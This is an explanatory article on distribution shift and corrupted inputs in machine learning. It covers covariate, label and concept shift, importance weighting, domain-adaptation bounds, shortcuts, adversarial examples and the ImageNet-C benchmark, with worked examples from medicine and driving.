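# Robustness to distribution shift and corrupted inputs in machine learning, and why small input errors matter in safety-critical use

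## What distribution shift and corrupted inputs are

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, into an output, such as a label or a recommendation. Its developers usually test it on examples much like the ones it learned from, but its users then apply it in other conditions, such as in another hospital or season, through a scratched lens, or to hastily typed text. A distribution describes which cases occur and how often, and distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model receives in use. Corruption is damage to an input, such as noise, blur or a typing error, that isn't intended to fool the model. Either can make a model with an excellent test score err often, and these errors can injure people when the model's output controls a car or guides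 medical treatment.

### The assumption behind a test score

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its correct output. The joint distribution $P(x, y)$ assigns a probability to every pair, so it determines which inputs are common and which outputs go with them. Developers usually assume that the training examples, the test examples and all future cases are independent draws from this distribution. They test the trained model $f$ on examples held back from training and report how often it is right.

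That held-out score stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, define the risk of a model as its average loss under the distribution it will meet in deployment:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,L(y, f(x))\,]$$

Here $L$ is the penalty for answering $f(x)$ when the correct answer is $y$. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R(f)$ is the error rate. The average loss on test examples drawn from $P$ approaches $R(f)$ as the number of examples grows. If the deployed model faces a different distribution $Q$, adding more test examples from $P$ makes the estimate of its loss under $P$ more precise but does not measure its loss under $Q$.

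The mismatch can go unnoticed within a single dataset. Suppose a model that analyzes brain recordings will be used on new patients. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 short recordings from 30 people amount to only 30 independent cases for that purpose. If recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data, repeated tests may give very similar results and still overstate how well the model will do on new patients.

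Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and all other data are called out-of-distribution. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain that models lose accuracy on out-of-distribution data because training reduces risk on the source distribution without accounting for risk on the target distribution. A model may still do well on the target distribution, but its test score on source data does not guarantee this.

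No method can guarantee that a model will still work after a shift without assuming something about what the shift leaves unchanged. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example, in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Someone who saw only the new pictures, without labels, could not tell that anything had changed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

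The usual classification follows from two ways of factoring the joint distribution, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out for software that predicts students' answers:

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

$P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each output given the input, and $P(x \mid y)$ is the probability of each input given the correct output.

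In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs may have to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but few or none of the training pictures looked like it. Careless data collection can also cause covariate shift. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of someone who compiles a set of handwritten characters and throws out the illegible ones, even though some characters are more likely than others to be illegible. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could have told the patients from the students almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. Features like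 these, which predict the answer in the training data but not in general, are called shortcuts.

In label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. For example, influenza is more common in January than in August, but a case looks much the same in either month. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public-health measures, and changes in demographics and clinical practice among the factors that affect disease rates.

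Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. The name for a soft drink varies across the United States, so the right label for the same drink depends on where the speaker is. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the same article is local news for one paper and world news for another. Concept shift is probably the hardest of the three to handle, because $P(y \mid x)$ is what the model is trained to learn, and it can change without any visible change in the inputs.

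Some authors require $P(x)$ to stay fixed in a concept shift, while Tamang and colleagues let it vary and also apply the term to new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It seems better to treat new classes separately, because a changed definition calls for new labels, whereas an unknown class calls for a model that can decline to answer.

The direction of cause and effect helps decide which assumption fits. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, follow earlier work in matching covariate shift to problems where the input causes the output, and label shift to problems where the output causes the input. Diseases cause symptoms, so diagnosis fits label shift. If a cough is the only input, it is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month but much stronger evidence during an epidemic. Because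 $P(y \mid x)$ changes, a correction that assumed covariate shift would go wrong.

Real changes rarely keep to one type. A hospital may take on an older population in the same month as an outbreak begins. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a model for such mixtures, in which the new distribution is the old one multiplied by a function of the input and a function of the output:

$$q(x, y) = h(x)\,g(y)\,p(x, y)$$

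Any sequence of covariate and label shifts has this form, and any shift of this form can be split into one covariate shift and one label shift. A change that pairs particular inputs with new outputs, as in the soft drinks example, may not have this form.

### A label shift in numbers

Medical testing shows how much can change while the model stays exactly as it was. Sensitivity is the probability that an ill person tests positive, and specificity the probability that a healthy person tests negative. The positive predictive value, which is what the patient wants to know, is the probability that someone with a positive result is ill. Writing $\pi$ for the share of patients who are ill, Bayes' rule gives

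$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}$$

A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be given to 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic, where half are ill, and then to 1,000 patients in a general practice, where 5% are ill.

| Per 1,000 patients | Half are ill | 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, test positive | 450 | 45 |
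| Ill, test negative | 50 | 5 |
| Healthy, test positive | 50 | 95 |
| Healthy, test negative | 450 | 855 |
| Positive predictive value | 450 of 500, or 90% | 45 of 140, or about 32% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy is the same in both places, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would not notice that a positive result, which used to mean the patient was very probably ill, now means the patient is probably healthy.

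The effect is even larger for rare conditions. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite figures from Germany's public health institute for a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Its positive predictive value is 81.6% when 10% of people are infected and 2.0% when 0.05% are. Clinicians do not reliably make this adjustment in their heads. Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, and the share of wrong answers ranged from 65.1% on the easiest to 93.0% on the hardest. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that combined correctness with confidence. The sample is small and the physicians came from two hospitals, but the result agrees with decades of earlier studies.

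Sensitivity and specificity do not change in the table because of the label-shift assumption, as Lipton and colleagues prove. The model's output depends on the illness only through the input. If ill patients produce the same distribution of inputs as before, they must also produce the same distribution of outputs, and the same is true of healthy patients. The share of positive results therefore gives the new rate of illness, $\pi$, without any new diagnoses. The expected share is $0.9\pi + 0.1(1 - \pi)$, or $0.1 + 0.8\pi$, so if 14% of results are positive, $\pi$ must be 5%.

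In practice the assumption holds only roughly. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, show that sensitivity and specificity usually vary with the mix of patients too, because borderline cases are easier to misjudge than clear ones and some places have more of them than others. In their hypothetical example, a test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study that compares hospital patients who have a bacterial infection with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92% in a study of the general population. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have the infection, the hospital study's figures imply that 78% of positive results are right, while the general population study's figures imply only 50%. A doctor who used the hospital study's figures and corrected only for prevalence would therefore be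 far too confident in a positive result.

### Corruption, perturbation, malformed input and adversarial examples

Shift is a property of a whole population of inputs. A second group of terms describes what can happen to one input. Besides corruption, there are three:

- A perturbation is a small change to an input that a tester makes to see whether the output stays stable, such as sliding a picture sideways by one pixel.
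- A malformed input has broken structure: a missing field, a wrong unit, a table whose columns have slipped.
- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a particular model err.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced the ImageNet-C set of damaged photographs, turned three of these ideas into measurable quantities. They start from a classifier $f$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary labelled images. For corruption, they take a set $C$ of damaging operations $c$, each with a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the world, and compute the average accuracy:

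$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\,\big]$$

In words: draw a type of damage, apply it to the images, count how often the model is still right, and average over types of damage. For perturbation, the set $\mathcal{E}$ contains small changes $\varepsilon$, and the comparison is with the model's own earlier answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)\big)\,\big]$$

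The correct label plays no part in this formula. A model that answered "cat" to every picture would score a perfect 100%, so stability is worth having only in a model that is also accurate. For adversarial examples, they quote a common formulation:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x + \delta) = y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is an amount added to the pixels, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size and $b$ is a small limit on that size. The minimum is the model's accuracy under the most harmful permitted change. As written, the formula applies the same $\delta$ to every image. Attackers more often craft a new one for each image, which either lowers accuracy further or leaves it unchanged.

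A model's average accuracy across kinds of input damage can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. Suppose 100 kinds of damage are equally common, and a model is right 95% of the time under 99 of them and never under the last. Its average accuracy is about 94%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. The average is the natural summary when the damage comes from weather and wear, which are not chosen to make the model fail. However, it hides any rare condition under which the model always fails, and it depends on how often each kind of damage occurs, which testers seldom know.

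The adversarial figure is not a safe lower bound on performance under ordinary corruption either, because the two formulas cover different sets of changes. Heavy fog changes an image far more than the limit $b$ allows, so a model could withstand every malicious change within that limit and still fail in fog.

Corruption causes distribution shift, because blurred images have a different $P(x)$ from sharp ones. Liu and colleagues therefore class corrupted images under a definition identical to covariate shift. This is reasonable as long as the correct answer can still be recovered from the damaged image. If blur makes a 3 indistinguishable from an 8, $P(y \mid x)$ changes too, and no model could recover the lost accuracy from the image alone.

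It is often unclear whether a damaged input is out-of-distribution for a language model, because the web text used to train it contains many misspellings. The experiments in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no typing errors, and then adding one error to each of a chosen percentage of words. Developers of commercial models do not have this control. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the training mixture of a large general-purpose model is usually opaque, so a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its training data.

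Malformed input has no standard formula, and it behaves differently from noise. Suppose a nurse enters a 70-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, 154, on a form that uses kilograms. The entry passes a check for impossible values because some adults do weigh 154 kilograms.

### From input to action

A use is safety-critical if a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, or severely damage property or the environment. The same image classifier can have harmless uses, such as sorting holiday photographs, and safety-critical ones, such as detecting whether the road ahead of a car is clear.

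Several steps separate an input from any harm it causes. A sensor records a scene, or a person types an entry. Software prepares this input by resizing the image, converting the units or splitting the text into pieces. The model then produces an output, often with a confidence score. A fixed threshold, a planning program or a clinician turns that output into a decision, which leads to an action such as engaging a brake, delivering a drug or sending a patient home.

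An error can enter at any of these points, and later steps may absorb it, pass it on or enlarge it. In the simplest case, such as the mistaken weight, they pass it on. If the dose is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, the patient should receive 7 milligrams, but the system calculates 15.4. The patient gets more than twice the intended amount even though the arithmetic is correct at every stage.

A small input error can abruptly change what a system does when the decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a car brakes for an obstacle only when the model's score reaches 0.50. If slight glare lowers the score from 0.51 to 0.49, the car doesn't brake. In another scene, the same glare might lower the score from 0.95 to 0.93, and the car would still brake. How much a small error matters therefore depends on how close the score is to the threshold, and on whether anything later in the process can catch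 the mistake before the action becomes irreversible.

The decision rule can also go out of date while the model's error rates stay the same. For example, a clinic might treat everyone who tests positive. If half its patients are ill, and one in ten of the people it treats is healthy, then a fall in the share of ill patients to 5% would raise that figure to about two in three with the same test.

In many systems, the action alters the next input, which engineers call a closed loop. A car that steers slightly wrong sees the road from a slightly wrong position a moment later. People's responses to a system can also change its inputs. In an example from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay and those in trainers tend to default, so it starts lending by footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, and the lender's rule has caused a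 concept shift because footwear no longer predicts repayment.

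## What theory says about error under shift and noise

Theoretical results about error after a shift rely on different assumptions about how the training and deployment distributions are related, and stronger assumptions give more precise results.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, only the frequency of the inputs changes. An average over training data therefore becomes an average over deployment data if each example counts in proportion to how much more common its input has become. That proportion is the importance weight:

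$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{test}}$ describes the inputs the model will meet in use. Multiplying the loss by $w(x)$ cancels $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ from the average and leaves $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ in its place:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\,L(y, f(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[L(y, f(x))\big]$$

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled test photographs, 990 taken by day and 10 by night, but half of the model's use will be at night. Each night photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each day photograph a weight of about 0.505. If the model misclassifies 20 day photographs and 3 night ones, its raw error is 2.3%, but its weighted error is 16%.

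The same weights can go into training. Shimodaira (2000) worked out when this helps in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. If the family of models is too simple to contain the true relation, as when fitting a straight line to a curve, the density ratio is the best weight given enough data, because the line should fit most closely where the deployment inputs lie. If the family contains the true relation, equal weights are best. With moderate data, the best choice lies between the two.

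Weighting fails where training data are absent. If the training data include no night photographs, $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is zero for every night scene and the ratio is undefined, so reweighting daytime pictures cannot show how the model performs on night scenes. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, state the requirement as overlap, meaning that any input that can occur in the target distribution can also occur in the source distribution.

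Sparse data can make the error estimate unreliable well before the overlap disappears. In the photograph example, 10 of the 1,000 pictures carry half the total weight, so one more mistake at night would raise the estimated error from 16% to 21%. The effective sample size, by a standard formula that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, is about 40. The 1,000 photographs therefore give an estimate about as precise as one from 40 photographs drawn from the deployment distribution.

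The weights may even have no upper limit. Suppose a sensor's readings follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation 1 in training and 2 in use. Every reading is possible in both settings, but the weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{3x^2/8}$, which is 0.5 at the centre and about 200 at $x = 4$. Its variance is infinite, so a single extreme reading can dominate the estimate. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) attempts to estimate and use unbounded weights like these.

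Developers seldom know the ratio and have to estimate it, which is hard when inputs have many features. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, point out that the ratio has to describe changes in every feature, including those irrelevant to the answer. For example, a new date stamp on a camera's pictures would change the weights and make the estimate noisier, even if the date had nothing to do with the answer. They compress the $p$ input features into a summary of $d$ features and compute weights on the summary. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their upper bound on the excess error then shrinks with the number of examples $n$ as $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ instead of $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$, where $\beta$ measures how smooth the problem is. For $\beta = 2$, halving the bound takes $2^{52}$ times as much data with 100 features, but about 23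 times as much with a five-feature summary. The faster rate requires a summary that keeps everything relevant to the answer, which a learned summary may not do.

Importance weights can lose their effect when used to train deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of adjustable parameters. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but for most ratios the final result was indistinguishable from training without them. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain mathematically why the effect fades when a network can separate the training classes completely. Roughly, a network that can fit every example doesn't have to fit low-weight examples worse to fit high-weight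 ones better. A penalty on large parameters restores some of the effect. The fading affects only training, so developers can still use weights to correct a held-out test score.

### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on target error that doesn't require covariate shift. They consider a classifier $h$ that gives yes-or-no answers and comes from a set $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers. Leaving aside the error from finite samples, their bound is

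$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T) + \lambda$$

The term $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the classifier's error rate on the source distribution, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.

The divergence term measures how differently the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ behave on the two sets of inputs. Any two of them, $h$ and $h'$, disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those shares over all pairs:

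$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T) = \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\,\mathbb{P}_S[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \mathbb{P}_T[h(x) \ne h'(x)]\,\big|$$

This quantity involves no correct answers, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it in principle.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. If it is large, no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well on both distributions, and low source error is little reason to expect low target error.

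To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On target data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $\epsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their disagreement rate on target data. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source data by at most half the divergence. On source data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the source rate is at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

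The bound rarely gives a usable number. Measuring $\lambda$ requires labelled target data, and as Ben-David and colleagues note, anyone with enough of it would not need to adapt a source classifier. Developers therefore have to assume that $\lambda$ is small.

The divergence is often close to its maximum as well. If two hospitals print different markers on their X-rays, a flexible set of classifiers will include two that agree on every image from one hospital and disagree on every image from the other. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound permits an error rate of 100%, even if the markers don't affect the model in question. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, attribute this weakness to the bound having to hold for every classifier in the set, rather than just the one a developer cares about.

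Finite samples make matters worse. The full theorem adds a term that depends on the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution, $m'$, and on the VC dimension $v$, which is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the bound holds with the extra term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v \log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

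Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory with linear classifiers that labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative from counts of 1,600 words and word pairs. For these classifiers, $v$ is 1,601. They had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews of each type and $\delta = 0.05$, the extra term is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would require about 420 million reviews of each type.

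Ben-David and colleagues said they had far too little data to produce meaningful numbers. They used the experiment to check the theory's qualitative predictions, which held up better. As a rough measure of distance, they trained a classifier to distinguish reviews of two product types. The easier the two types were to tell apart, the more accuracy a sentiment classifier lost when trained on one and tested on the other. The theory can therefore help a developer choose the nearest of several sources of training data, even when it can't guarantee the resulting accuracy.

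Later bounds mostly have the same problems. Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 of them and found that 22 contained a term that nobody can estimate without target labels or a further assumption, and that none of the original papers had calculated its whole bound. They then computed four bounds for networks that classified handwritten digits and chest X-rays. All four exceeded 1, even though they chose favourable conditions, with guaranteed overlap, known importance weights and a largest weight of about 11.

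Some of the bounds fell below 1 when Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to choose a better starting distribution for the network's parameters. This helped because the bounds grow with the distance that training moves the parameters from that distribution. The tightest bound they could compute without target labels used importance weighting. It multiplies the penalty for limited data by the largest weight, so the weight of 50 in the photograph example would make the bound much looser. The guarantee also applies to the average of many networks drawn at random around the trained one, not to the single network a hospital would install.

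Rosenfeld and Garg got tighter results by bounding the error of one specific model. They train a second, simple classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. If the model's disagreement with the true labels rises from source to target by no more than its disagreement with the critic does, the rise in disagreement with the critic limits the extra error on the target. In tests on 11 image datasets, the bound held in 98.9% of cases for models trained in the usual ways and was off by 15 percentage points on average. Four earlier methods, which estimate the error instead of bounding it, were off by 7 to 11 points, but the true error was no higher than their estimate in only 12% to 30% of cases. For networks trained to make source and target data look alike, the bound held in only 75% of cases, as Rosenfeld and Garg had expected,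 because that training hides the differences the critic needs. The assumption about the critic is plausible for many shifts, but a developer can't verify it for a new shift without target labels.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

A model can do well on source data for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. For example, a task might have two equally common classes and two yes-or-no features whose errors are independent. One feature is a shortcut that matches the label in 95% of the training data, and the other is a sound feature that matches it in 80%. A model that follows the shortcut scores 95% on held-out data. If the shortcut matches the label only 50% of the time in use, the model's accuracy also drops to 50%, while a model that followed the sound feature would still score 80%.

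Giving the model both features doesn't solve the problem. In the training data, the shortcut favors the class it indicates by 19 to 1, and the sound feature does so by 4 to 1. Because the shortcut is stronger evidence, the most accurate combination always gives the shortcut's answer. The sound feature affects only the confidence, which is 98.7% when the features agree and 82.6% when they conflict. After the shift they agree half the time, so the model is about 91% confident on average but right only 50% of the time.

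This case is simple enough to calculate the Ben-David bound. Let $\mathcal{H}$ contain only the two single-feature classifiers. The shortcut's source error is 0.05. The two classifiers disagree on 23% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs, so half the divergence is 0.27. The sound feature has the lower total error, 0.20 on the source and 0.20 on the target, so $\lambda$ is 0.40. The bound on the shortcut's target error is therefore $0.05 + 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.72$, and the actual error is 0.50. The bound holds but is too loose to show that the model does no worse than a coin toss.

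*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a model can come to depend on a shortcut. In the first, a structural failure, using the shortcut helps the model fit the training data. Its example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the images don't show, so a model would have to use the ink to get the best possible test score. But the model is meant to help doctors make that judgment, so in practice the ink would not be there yet.

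In the other kind of failure, the training data don't favour the shortcut over a sound rule. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models with about the same held-out score. Which one it produces may depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number used to set a network's initial parameters. The procedure could therefore produce a good model that developers couldn't identify from its held-out score.

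One of their illustrations is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period of $D$ days. Early on, cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so case counts can determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with a ten-day infectious period gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a two-day period, so both versions fit the early data equally well. At the peak, however, 30% of the population is infected at once in the ten-day version, compared with less than 5% in the two-day version.

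D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On the most heavily pixelated images in ImageNet-C, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do best on damaged ones. They also trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease. These copies varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies whose confidence was similarly accurate on the familiar cameras differed markedly in how accurate their confidence was on the new one.

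Average accuracy on the pixelated pictures was 19.7%. All 50 copies lost more than half their accuracy, and the choice of seed made a difference of only a few points, so most of the loss was common to every copy. However, changing the seed explores only a small part of the range of models that fit the training data, so the experiment gives a conservative estimate of underspecification.

### Sensitivity and the decision boundary

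The theory so far compares whole distributions. A separate line of theory covers how far a small change to a single input can move the output. Let $g(x)$ be a model's score. It has Lipschitz constant $K$ if, for any two inputs,

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$$

where $\|x - x'\|$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between them. A change of size $r$ can therefore move the score by at most $Kr$. If a decision depends on a threshold $t$, no change smaller than $|g(x) - t|/K$ can reverse it. This is a lower limit on the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, the surface on which the score equals the threshold.

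Suppose $K$ is 0.1 for the car that brakes at a score of 0.50. To stop the car from braking, a change in the input must be at least 0.1 in size when the score is 0.51, and at least 4.5 when the score is 0.95.

For a deep network, it is hard to find a useful Lipschitz constant $K$, which bounds how much the network can enlarge a difference between inputs. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but if each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, the product is about a million. The true sensitivity is usually far lower, because the differences that one layer enlarges most are rarely those that the next layer enlarges most. With such a large $K$, the guarantee is correct but covers only very small input changes. Averaging a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input can give guarantees that cover larger changes. In a closed loop, where a model's outputs affect its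 later inputs, each time step can multiply the error again, so errors accumulate.

### What errors in noise reveal about the boundary

Random noise gives another way to estimate the distance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a model whose decision boundary is flat and lies at distance $d$ from a correctly classified image. They add Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single random number with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The model errs when this number exceeds $d$, so

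$$\text{error rate} = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the model errs on 1% of noisy copies. Since $\Phi(-2.33)$ is about 0.01, the boundary is 0.23 away. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the length of the noise does. Many ImageNet classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values, so the noise typically has length $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 39. A model that withstands 99% of random changes of about that length can therefore fail under a chosen change of length 0.23, about 170 times shorter. Spread evenly over the picture, that change would alter each value by 0.0006, well under one step on the usual 256-level scale.

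Lowering the error rate moves the boundary away only slowly:

| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest image that it misclassified. For networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, most results were close to the formula's predictions, but individual images could be far from them. For a picture of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest image classified as a miniature poodle would be 0.246 away, and the search found one at 0.189. The search also found an image classified as an indri,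 a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A search can miss closer errors, so the true distances may be smaller.

For boundaries of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far typical noisy images can be from an error, but it sets no such limit for the clean image. If a model errs on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of all noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an error. Yet the model could err only on images more than 38.96 away from the clean one. Because the length of the noise hardly varies, about 1% of noisy copies would still fall beyond that distance. Ford and colleagues' finding that errors lie close to clean images is therefore an observation about particular networks, and they found an exception. A network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits withstood small chosen changes better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

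It is also unclear how much these nearby errors matter when nobody is attacking the system. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between classes. With practically unlimited training data, ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, where people also find the images hard to classify. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, but 90% of them disappeared when the altered image had to remain one that the task could produce. The nearest error in pixel values may therefore be an image that no camera would record.

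Resistance to noise also doesn't always carry over to other kinds of corruption. Ford and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network against attacks improved its average accuracy on corrupted images but lowered its accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the network classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 86% for an ordinarily trained network. Fog and low contrast change many pixels together in a regular pattern, so the formula for independent noise doesn't apply to them.

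## Experiments that corrupt images and sensor data

A network that classifies noisy images well can still fail on foggy ones, so a useful test has to cover many kinds of corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to do this. They took ImageNet's validation photographs, which span 1,000 classes and aren't used in training, and applied 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Each photograph therefore has 75 corrupted versions, all with the same correct label as the original.

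| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the random arrival of light particles, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, frosted windows, a fast-moving or approaching camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, stretching of small regions, enlargement, file compression |

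Software generates all the damage with some random variation, so each picture gets a different fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how well a model handles kinds of damage it wasn't trained on. They supply four other corruptions for tuning models: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (such as mud on a lens) and exaggerated or faded colours.

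### From error rates to a single score

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides an object, while a change in brightness seldom does, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare each model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a model's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

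$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A model's corruption error is its error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's on the same corruption, and the mCE is the average across corruptions, so an mCE of 80 doesn't mean that a model errs on 80% of damaged images. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet errs on 88.6% of images on average and ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80, so ResNet-50 errs on about 71%. Under changed brightness, AlexNet errs on 56.5% and ResNet-50's corruption error is 57, so ResNet-50 errs on about 32%. Dividing by AlexNet's error also makes improvements count more on corruptions where AlexNet errs less. Correcting one more image in a hundred lowers the mCE 1.6 times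 as much under changed brightness as under impulse noise, where AlexNet's error is 92.3%.

A model can get a better mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. To measure the decline itself, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's clean error first:

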